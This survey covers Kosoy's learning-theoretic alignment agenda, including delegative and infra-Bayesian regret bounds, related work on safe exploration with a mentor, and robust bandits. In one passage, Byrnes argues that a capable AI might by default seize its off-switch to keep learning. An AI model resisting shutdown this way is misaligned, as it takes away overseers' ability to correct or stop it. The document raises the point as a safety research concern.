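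Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, calls Kosoy's method "desiderata-first" in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021). Kosoy defines a property that would make an AI safe, then looks for an algorithm that provably has it. Byrnes and many others in alignment start instead from a kind of algorithm that might become very powerful, and ask how to make it safe.

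One of Kosoy's desired properties is the "Hippocratic principle" that an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone. She then proposed an algorithm to satisfy it, in which the AI shares a keyboard with the user. The user regularly estimates their chances of success or failure within the next hour, day or month. The AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions later make them more optimistic. It can then sample, say, five things the user might do in the next hour and choose the most promising. If the user's own chance of disaster in that hour is 1%, the AI's is at most about 5%, even if it mistakes the dangerous options for the best ones. It takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. The argument assumes that users judge their own risk of disaster accurately, which is a demanding assumption when they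 are working on a hard problem.

Learning theorists also state guarantees before looking for algorithms, and PAC learning began as a definition. But they usually take the guarantee from earlier work, then remove an assumption, improve a bound, or prove that the bound is the best possible. For yes-or-no classification, this produced a nearly complete answer. A single number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, largely determines how many examples a hypothesis class requires. When Kosoy wrote in 2023, reinforcement learning had nothing as good. She listed the search for an equivalent among her research directions but suggested giving it lower priority because mainstream academics were already working on it. She gave the same reason for not prioritising the theory of deep learning, and added that breakthroughs there might make AI more capable.

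By contrast, *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from training and focuses on how its dynamics and built-in biases affect generalisation. Kosoy's choice of neglected problems is a sensible division of labour, but it also means that few theorists already have a result that her work would improve.

Kosoy compares the theorems she wants to those of cryptography. A cryptographer proves that if some function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, then a protocol is secure. The proof covers every attack within the model, including ones nobody has thought of, so people can concentrate on checking the assumptions. As she points out, such a proof doesn't help a user whose password is their birthday. Alignment proofs would similarly rest on facts about people and hardware that mathematics can't establish. Alignment is in a somewhat weaker position than the analogy suggests,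 because cryptographers have agreed definitions of security and assumptions that outsiders have spent decades trying to break.

Kosoy argues for studying agency in general, and not just the systems that companies are building, by considering what follows if some aspect of agency is not understood. If an AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If an AI has it but nobody knows why or how, the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. The argument will persuade only people who accept both claims. Someone who thinks that limited systems can provide enough protection, or that training can align abilities nobody fully understands, has less reason to want a complete theory first.

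### Infra-Bayesian physicalism and Physicalist Superimitation

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to remove the agent's privileged viewpoint. Their agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, together with the results of computations. A mathematical operation, the "bridge transform", determines which computations the universe runs. The agent looks for places where its own source code is running, and expects to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. They prove theorems about this construction, but it remains a conjecture that agents should reason this way. Gergely Szűcs, who applied the framework to quantum mechanics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls it "still somewhat tentative". In the framework's original form, an agent could not assign negative value to running a computation, so it could not object to, for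 example, a simulation of someone suffering. In her own review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the conflict between this restriction and human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without the restriction, and she says the problem appears to be solved.

Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed Computational Superimitation, is a proposed protocol for an AI that pursues its user's goals better than the user can. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI finds all the agents and identifies the user among them, for instance as the one it exchanged messages with in a closed room when it first started. It infers the user's goals as they were before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing the user. It then chooses the policy that best serves those goals on average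 across the hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the protocol as "currently informal", and nobody has proved that it is aligned. The case for it relies on inferring goals from behaviour, and Kosoy's first uniqueness conjecture about that inference failed. It also relies on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar beliefs. Kosoy says that the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this protocol.

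### Byrnes's reservation

If a regret bound covers everything an AI outputs, it seems to rule out many dangers at once. The AI wouldn't seize control of its off-switch, for example, because that would score badly and violate the bound. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. He thinks Kosoy is doing great work and should continue, but he doubts that anyone could prove such a bound for a very capable AI without first solving the problems it is supposed to rule out.

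Byrnes's main reason concerns where an AI's knowledge comes from. An AI that helps invent a better microscope may need concepts that no human has thought of, and Byrnes doubts that it could find them by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. It would have to experiment with its own thoughts, set itself subgoals such as understanding a branch of mathematics, and learn which ways of thinking are fruitful. Such a system is already pursuing goals while it builds its model of the world, and by default it might seize its off-switch to keep learning. Any proof of a regret bound would then have to deal with that danger explicitly.

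Byrnes included Kosoy's replies in his post. She writes that she is considering "a particular class of desiderata", not a particular class of algorithms, so her approach doesn't depend on simple Bayesian updating. Her framework can represent a dangerous agent inside the learning process as a malign hypothesis in the prior. She agrees that agents must learn from their own thinking, and has a model in which an agent chooses which programs to run and learns from their outputs.

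These replies answer the objection that Kosoy's approach leaves out the danger, but they don't show that a proof is achievable for the kind of system Byrnes describes. In her later note on the agenda, Kosoy wrote that this model of thinking seemed increasingly important but still lacked an in-depth analysis.

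## Regret bounds when some mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the guarantees Kosoy wants are still unproved, but she has proved a regret bound for agents that may fall into traps. Her agent can hand any decision to a mentor. This gets around the two-world argument, because the agent can learn from the mentor's choice before it risks one of its own. Kosoy presented the result in 2019 at a workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR, one of the large general conferences.

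### An agent that delegates when unsure

Kosoy calls a mentor "ε-sane" if in every state it avoids actions that lead into a trap and takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. The mentor may otherwise perform badly. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, a mentor that picks at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would keep losing a fixed amount per round, so a good regret bound requires the agent to do better than its mentor.

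The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves in each state. The agent gives all of them equal weight at first, divides time into intervals of τ rounds, and then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the surviving hypotheses. If the mentor might take this action under every one of them, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under at least one of them, the agent delegates and watches what the mentor does.
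3. After each round, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it is currently following, it takes any action that passes the safety check until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

In the two-world example, the agent needs to delegate only once to learn which world it is in. A sane mentor takes action 1 in world A and action 2 in world B. Suppose the agent draws A and considers action 1. Because the mentor would never take this action in B, the agent delegates. The mentor takes action 1, which rules out B.

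Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small risks. Otherwise, a far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate for a very long time. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most about ηN.

### How large the bound is

Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that an agent could lose. She proves that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, then whichever hypothesis is true, the agent's regret is less than

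C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, C is an unspecified constant, and t measures roughly how much reward the agent can lose from a mistake that doesn't lead into a trap. Over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, the total loss grows like the horizon to the power 3/4, which is faster than the usual square root but still sublinear.

The exponent comes from balancing four kinds of loss. Averaged over the hypotheses, and ignoring constants, they are:

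- ηN from discarding the truth
- t/τ from ending intervals in a worse state than necessary
- √((1 − γ)τ·ln N/η) from following wrong hypotheses
- (1 − γ)τ·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η² from delegating

If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and τ grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4). Multiplying a bound on the average regret by another factor of N gives a bound on the worst case.

The delegation term is bounded because the agent learns something each time it delegates. It delegates only if hypotheses with a total weight of at least η differ from the rest on what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor provides information on the order of ηε. The agent starts with ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε).

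To see how large the bound is in practice, suppose that C = 1, t = 1, ε = 0.5 and there are two actions. With two hypotheses and 1 − γ = 10^(−8), a horizon of 100 million rounds, the regret is below about 0.04. Kosoy's accompanying bound on delegations implies that the agent has at least a 90% chance of delegating at most 11,000 times. With 100 hypotheses, though, the regret bound stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until 1 − γ is below about 3 × 10^(−14), a horizon of some 37 trillion rounds. One hundred hypotheses is very few, since seven yes-or-no questions about the world already produce 128. The agent may do much better than the bound, and Kosoy expected that one could prove other bounds, for instance in terms of the numbers of states and actions.

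The theorem also requires the true world and the mentor's true behaviour to be on the list, and someone has to tune the algorithm to a particular γ in advance. The most demanding assumption is that the mentor is sane. Kosoy called such a requirement unrealistic for humans in an earlier version of the result, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). A sane mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that protects people from disasters they couldn't prevent themselves, which was the use she cared about most.

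Her follow-up post *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes this assumption. It divides states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and requires sanity only in the safe ones. In dangerous states, the mentor is allowed to lose some long-term value. The regret bound then also depends on how long it takes to avert the catastrophe. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose announcement *New paper* (2019) mentions this variant among the results missing from the workshop paper. Another of these results covers "corrupt" states, in which neither the rewards nor the mentor's advice can be trusted. Under certain assumptions, the agent never enters them.

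### Surviving every round

Kosoy's agent needs a list of complete hypotheses about the world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) replaces the list with the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

In their model, the agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff for a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of surviving all the rounds. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, even though its average loss of 0.001 per round looks excellent by the usual standard. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's overall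 chance of survival minus the agent's, and require this regret to tend to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The agent never observes its payoffs, since in real life people see whether an accident happened, not how likely it was.

Their similarity assumption is called local generalisation. Let μ(x, y) be the payoff of action y for input x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action. For any two inputs x and x′,

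|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If a mentor has shown the agent how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a patient with a 3.1 mm spot.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. In their construction, inputs are random points on a line of length 1 divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss determines which. The other action is slightly risky at the centre of the section and harmless at its edges, so the payoffs change slowly enough to satisfy local generalisation.

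Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then never asks about at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. With too few sections, the agent could ask about each one, and with as many sections as rounds, the mistakes would be too harmless to make catastrophe nearly certain. The proof therefore lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

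The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They require either that the class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated, or that it has a finite Littlestone dimension, a similar measure for inputs chosen by an adversary. These are standard conditions for online learning when no mistake is catastrophic.

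The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever its proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never shown it that action for a nearby input. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar actions limit how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they make total regret and the rate of asking tend to zero.

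### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. The ICML paper left open whether an agent in an MDP with traps and no resets could keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They measure regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory, so falling into a trap counts against the agent.

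Their proof uses three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. For inputs with n dimensions, the steps are as follows:

1. Start with an algorithm that learns the mentor's correct action after every round, in a setting without catastrophes. Let it ask only about k times in T rounds, at random. Its bound on the number of mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k. With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the bound is on the order of T^(1/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms.
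2. Make the agent also ask whenever its proposed action is unfamiliar by more than a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). No mistake can then cost more than L times this distance, so the total risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)).
3. Use the same algorithm in an MDP. Its regret there is at most about T times the total risk from step 2, or on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Although low risk doesn't usually mean high reward, it does in the third step because the agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The guarantee from step 2 therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including those that represent the probability of moving into a particular set of states. An agent that nearly matches the mentor on all of these must end up in good states nearly as often as the mentor does.

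Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear, but only barely if the dimension n is large. The bound on average regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting it down to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds in one dimension, 10^22 in ten dimensions and 10^202 in a hundred. Each extra dimension multiplies the requirement by 100, because the agent has to ask about points throughout the space before every situation has a familiar one nearby. Traps don't seem to make this worse, since Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko proved a bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every mistake is recoverable.

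The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones, and building its finite set of policies takes a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a data set of past examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Two earlier bounds with outside help

Plaut and colleagues found only two earlier papers that use outside help to guarantee low regret on reward when traps are possible. One is Kosoy's, and the other is *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019). In the second paper, the agent can request rollouts, which show what would happen if it followed a policy of its choice. Maillard and colleagues prove that in a large class of MDPs with traps, a version of regret grows only like √T, while the number of rollout steps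 the agent observes grows like log T. In small grid worlds, their agent beat standard algorithms that assume every mistake is recoverable.

These rates are far better than those in the later work, but the bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts are linear in T.

Both 2019 papers assume a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, arguing that a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. They add that both earlier bounds grow linearly with the number of states, but this number doesn't appear in Kosoy's stated bound, which depends on the number of hypotheses instead. They also object that Kosoy's agent has to update its beliefs over all its hypotheses, which is intractable unless the list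 is short or has a special structure.

Kosoy's theorem is stronger in one important respect, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to do much better than a safe but mediocre mentor. The Berkeley theorem guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. The first of Cohen and Hutter's results about their pessimistic agent gives a similar guarantee, but without a rate.

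*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists the University of California, Berkeley, as its authors' affiliation. Lummis (2025), in *GSAI Seminar December 2025*, introduces Plaut as a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the alignment group that Russell founded there. Plaut and colleagues published the paper in 2026 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a leading mainstream journal. Laurent Orseau, who edited the paper for the journal, had co-written *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so its publication there is weaker evidence of interest from outside the alignment community than publication in a mainstream journal would usually be. The paper still draws heavily on mainstream tools, including recent results by the Berkeley learning theorist Nika Haghtalab and her colleagues on inputs that are not too concentrated.

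Maillard and three colleagues came to the problem from reinforcement learning theory. One of them, Ortner, had also co-written a standard regret bound for MDPs without traps. Mainstream theorists were therefore aware of the problem, but they usually approach safety differently.

### Safe exploration with a known fallback

The usual mainstream model is the constrained MDP, in which actions have costs as well as rewards and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. In some papers, the agent knows the exact constraint in advance, so it never has to discover what is dangerous. In others, the costs are unknown, but the agent is given a policy known to be safe and is reset to a starting state after every episode.

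Zuo and Stradi prove one of the newest results of this kind in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026). Their agent knows a policy that stays below the limit by at least d. To try a new policy whose cost is uncertain, it tosses a biased coin to choose between that policy and the safe one. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 8, and the new one could cost as much as 14. If the agent runs the safe policy two-thirds of the time, the expected cost is at most ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 14 = 10. As it becomes more certain about the new policy's cost, it can use that policy more often.

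If d is small, the agent has to run the safe policy most of the time and learns slowly. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first searches for a policy with a wider margin, without breaking the constraint, and then uses that policy as its fallback. If ρ is the widest margin that any policy achieves, regret after T episodes grows like

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the way this bound depends on T, d and ρ. With a million episodes, d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the formula gives 1,010. The original analysis of the algorithm they build on gave √T/d², or 100,000, and their own improved analysis of it gives 10,000. Since 2021, a series of papers has improved such bounds one factor at a time, whereas Kosoy had no earlier bound of the same kind to improve.

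However, these constraints limit the expected cost, not the actual cost. In the example, the agent runs the possibly excessive policy in a third of episodes. If the cost is the number of crashes and the limit is 0.001 per episode, the agent may crash about ten times in 10,000 episodes, and the resets let it continue after each crash. This is reasonable for a budget of money or energy, but Plaut and colleagues require that the agent's total added risk of catastrophe tend to zero. Trying to achieve this in a constrained MDP by lowering the limit to 1/T per episode would make the regret bound useless. The margin ρ cannot exceed the limit, so it would be at most 1/T and the bound would be at least T^(3/2).

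Other recent work allows the agent to break the constraint while it learns but limits the total violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps the total violation almost constant, with regret that grows like T^(5/6). Neither guarantee helps if a single violation is fatal. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps the known fallback, and its agent can switch to it partway through an episode.

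Safe bandits rely on similar assumptions. In a conservative bandit, for example, a company tries new strategies but has to keep its revenue above a fixed baseline. Lattimore, Hutter's former student, co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced this model. Liaw and Plaut (2025) explain in *Learning When Not to Learn* that work on safe fallbacks generally assumes that the harm in any one round is bounded and that the fallback satisfies the constraint by a known margin. Under these assumptions, the agent can explore aggressively with some fixed probability.

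Liaw and Plaut drop both assumptions and the mentor. In each round, their agent either abstains, which earns zero, or runs an existing policy that can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If all the inputs are very unfamiliar, the agent can't find out whether the policy works without risking disaster, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Between these extremes, they give an algorithm that acts only on inputs within a trusted region around the familiar ones, and stops acting wherever it has seen enough evidence of harm. Its regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, although the bound again grows exponentially with the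 number of dimensions.

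## Infra-Bayesianism and its restatement as robust bandits

Kosoy's bound for agents with a mentor requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. A robot that shares a kitchen with people can't meet this requirement, because one of its hypotheses would have to give the exact probability of everything they might do. Kosoy and Appel therefore let each hypothesis describe only part of the world and have the agent assume the worst about the rest. They developed this idea in forum posts in 2020 under the name infra-Bayesianism and later restated it as a theory of bandits.

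### Credal sets

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduces the idea with the Ellsberg paradox, a classic experiment on choice. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Within each urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as a $100 bet on black, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No single probability of red can explain this, because if red has probability q, the two bets are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100 for either urn.

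A credal set, or closed convex set of distributions, can explain it if the agent values each option at its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set. If the agent believes only that red's probability is between 40% and 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40, and so is the same bet on black. The set can be assumed convex, meaning it includes all mixtures of its members, because adding a mixture never changes the lowest expectation.

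In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. When the agent acts, an adversary picks any distribution from that action's set and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The adversary represents whatever nobody can model and need not be a real opponent. The kitchen robot could use ordinary probabilities for how a cup moves when pushed and a wide credal set for where people will walk. The true world must still satisfy some hypothesis in the class, but the hypothesis no longer has to describe it completely.

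### Regret against a guaranteed value

Suppose a gambler knows that machine A's average payout can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and may change between rounds, while machine B's is exactly 0.5. A guarantees only 0.4, so the best average payout the gambler can guarantee, the maximin value, is 0.5 per round. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), the paper that COLT accepted, measures regret against this value. Over 1,000 rounds the benchmark is 500, and a gambler who always plays B has no regret. If A averages 0.9 throughout, the best machine in hindsight earns 900, which is 400 more than this gambler earns.

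With only two machines, this standard is lower than it needs to be, since known algorithms can compete with the best machine in hindsight even against an adversary. In larger problems, competing with the best choice in hindsight can be infeasible. Yi Tian and colleagues had studied robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses from a set of possible probabilities for moving between states, and found a family of them where regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

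The maximin benchmark also becomes more demanding as the hypothesis class grows, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the gambler's class includes a second hypothesis, that A's average is between 0.8 and 0.9. If A pays 0.9 on average, both hypotheses are true, and low regret on the second requires earning close to 800.

This kind of regret bound also rules out the contrived policy from the discussion of nonrealizability, which plays the worse action as long as its observations alternate. If a partial hypothesis specifies which action is better but doesn't restrict the pattern of observations, the alternating environment satisfies it. A bound for that hypothesis therefore applies to this environment, even if nobody considered it in advance.

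### The forum version and its update rule

Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Kosoy published the first posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss their work. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, restate the central definitions. The basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure, which values a reward function f at

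λ·E_μ[f] + b,

where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b an offset. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and the agent evaluates each policy by the worst of them.

The offset keeps the agent from abandoning its own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent wins $1 if the ball drawn is yellow. Otherwise it learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and then bets on red or black to win $1. Planning to bet on black gives a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the mix, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, so the agent plans to bet on black.

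Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each possible mix separately, red still has a chance of at least 1/3, but black's chance could be zero, since all 60 balls might have been yellow, so it switches to red, contrary to its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update also records how much yellow would have contributed to the expected payoff under each mix. If yellow had probability y, red keeps its weight of 1/3, black keeps 2/3 − y, and yellow's contribution is recorded as an offset of y. A bet on black is then worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3 for every mix, while a bet on red is worth 1/3 + y, which may be as low as 1/3, so the agent sticks to black. Rescaling the values afterwards doesn't change their order. If there is only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

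### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy wrote her thesis at the Hebrew University under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote *Understanding Machine Learning*. The thesis leaves out a-measures and analyzes how fast an agent can learn which credal set belongs to each action.

One of its examples is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total and lets the adversary choose the split. An ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't apply, because a given setting of the lights has no fixed distribution of outcomes. The usual adversarial algorithms don't apply either, because there are infinitely many settings and a small change to one might suddenly alter how people drive.

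Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and acts on the one with the highest maximin value. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially, then discards the hypotheses that don't fit. This optimism is safe because the agent earns about that value as long as the average outcome is consistent with the chosen hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

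For hypotheses with Z parameters, regret over N rounds grows like Z²√N, multiplied by factors that depend on the geometry of the credal sets. Regret grows only logarithmically in N if there is a suitable gap, such as when the best action's worst case always beats every other action's best case by a fixed margin.

The theorem requires equations, such as a fixed average number of trips. Inequalities, such as "machine A pays at least 0.4", are harder to learn. Kosoy reports that simple bandits with an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. She also analyses a family of problems whose actions are the points of a sphere in D dimensions, and which approaches a problem defined by inequalities. Regret in these problems can grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), or N^0.9 for D = 21. A guarantee can therefore be nearly useless even if every hypothesis has a short description.

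### The decision-estimation coefficient

The COLT paper builds on a more general theory from mainstream research. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) in 2021 to measure how hard it is to learn to act well in a given class of environments. Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han refined it in a 2023 COLT paper.

The DEC treats each round as a game. The agent has a current estimate M̄ of the world and chooses a probability distribution p over actions. An opponent then picks the hypothesis M under which p does worst, but only from hypotheses that p would barely distinguish from the estimate:

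dec_ε(M̄) = min over p, max over M of { best reward under M − average reward of p under M },

where M must satisfy: average over p of D²(M̄(a), M(a)) ≤ ε².

D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Any hypothesis outside the limit predicts noticeably different outcomes for the agent's planned actions, so the agent will soon find out if it is true. The coefficient is the regret that remains among the hypotheses within the limit.

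Suppose two slot machines each pay out half the time according to the estimate, while under each alternative hypothesis one of them pays out more often by Δ. If the agent picks a machine at random, the squared distance averages about Δ²/4, so the opponent can use only gaps up to 2ε. The agent picks the wrong machine half the time, so it loses at most about ε per round on average. With ε near 1/√T, the loss over T rounds adds up to about √T, the usual rate for bandits.

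In Kosoy's password game, the coefficient stays high down to much smaller values of ε. Suppose that entering a whole 40-bit password counts as one action and that the estimate is that no password works. Whatever p the agent chooses, there is at least one password it tries with probability at most 2^(−40). The hypothesis that this password works stays within the limit until ε falls below 2^(−20), about one in a million, and the regret under that hypothesis is nearly 1.

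Appel and Kosoy make three changes to handle sets. First, they use a one-sided distance, which is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the hypothesis's credal set. For example, an estimate that machine A pays 0.6 is at distance zero from the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.9". Second, they calculate the agent's reward from the estimate, because the hypothesis gives only a worst case and the adversary may allow a higher reward. Third, they soften the cutoff, so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance counts half instead of not at all. Without this "fuzzy" version, they could not bound the regret for hypotheses far from the estimate.

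### A prediction market as estimator

The agent also needs estimates, and averaging past outcomes is not enough because the adversary can change its behavior. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. Each bettor bets against the market's forecast whenever that forecast lies outside its hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

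If a hypothesis is true, its bettor reliably makes money whenever the market is wrong about it. With 1,000 hypotheses, each bettor starts with about 1/2,000 of the total wealth and can't own more than all of it, so its wealth can grow at most about 2,000-fold. This limits the market's errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error relative to a true hypothesis never exceeds ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, this bound is about 12, however many rounds there are.

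A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate rewards. Suppose the hypothesis says that a machine pays at least 0.7, and the machine always pays 0.8. If the market keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast never violates the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards. Over 10,000 rounds with δ = 1%, the total overestimate is then at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

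In each round, the full algorithm takes the market's estimate, computes the p that minimises the fuzzy DEC among the surviving hypotheses, and samples an action from it. It discards a hypothesis once the market's total error relative to it exceeds the bound above. Its regret is at most

2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ,

where dec_ε is now the largest fuzzy DEC over all estimates, α is the bound on overestimation, and ε is the square root of the error bound divided by T.

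### What the bounds achieve

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. They prove that a class is learnable if the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimator's errors are sublinear. If the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, the class is not learnable.

This characterises power-law learnability, but the bounds on the rate are not tight. For example, if the DEC shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2), ignoring the estimation term. Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for ordinary bandits and MDPs nearly match.

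The paper also improves two existing bounds. The first is for robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps. Tian and colleagues had proved regret of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), and Appel and Kosoy get H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. One factor of H in this improvement comes from Appel and Kosoy's stronger assumption about the size of rewards. The new bound also grows more slowly with T, as √T rather than T^(2/3), but without the factor of H, and ignoring constants, it is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions.

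The proof uses the fact that an agent can act well without fully understanding its environment. The class of all robust MDPs is too large to estimate directly, so Appel and Kosoy replace each one with a simpler substitute. For every state and time step, the substitute specifies one recommended action and a single constraint on its outcome, and allows any outcome after other actions. Low regret on the substitute implies low regret on the original.

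The second improvement reduces the factor Z² to Z in Kosoy's own bound for hypotheses with Z parameters, as in classical linear bandits. With 20 parameters, the bound is 20 times smaller, so an agent needs 1/400 as many rounds to guarantee a given average regret.

These are statistical results, and the algorithm for robust MDPs is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order √T for these MDPs. Later work on running time includes a polynomial-time learner and proofs of NP-hardness.

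### From infradistributions to robust models

The thesis and the COLT paper use very little of the forum vocabulary. The thesis replaces infradistributions with credal sets and uses "lower prevision" for the worst-case expectation. Both are standard terms in imprecise probability, an established field that represents beliefs as sets of distributions. The COLT paper uses "imprecise belief" for the set and "robust" for nearly everything else, which ties it to the literature on robust MDPs. Appel and Kosoy do not assume, as most of that literature does, that the sets are balls around a known kind of model or that the agent trains in a simulator at their centre.

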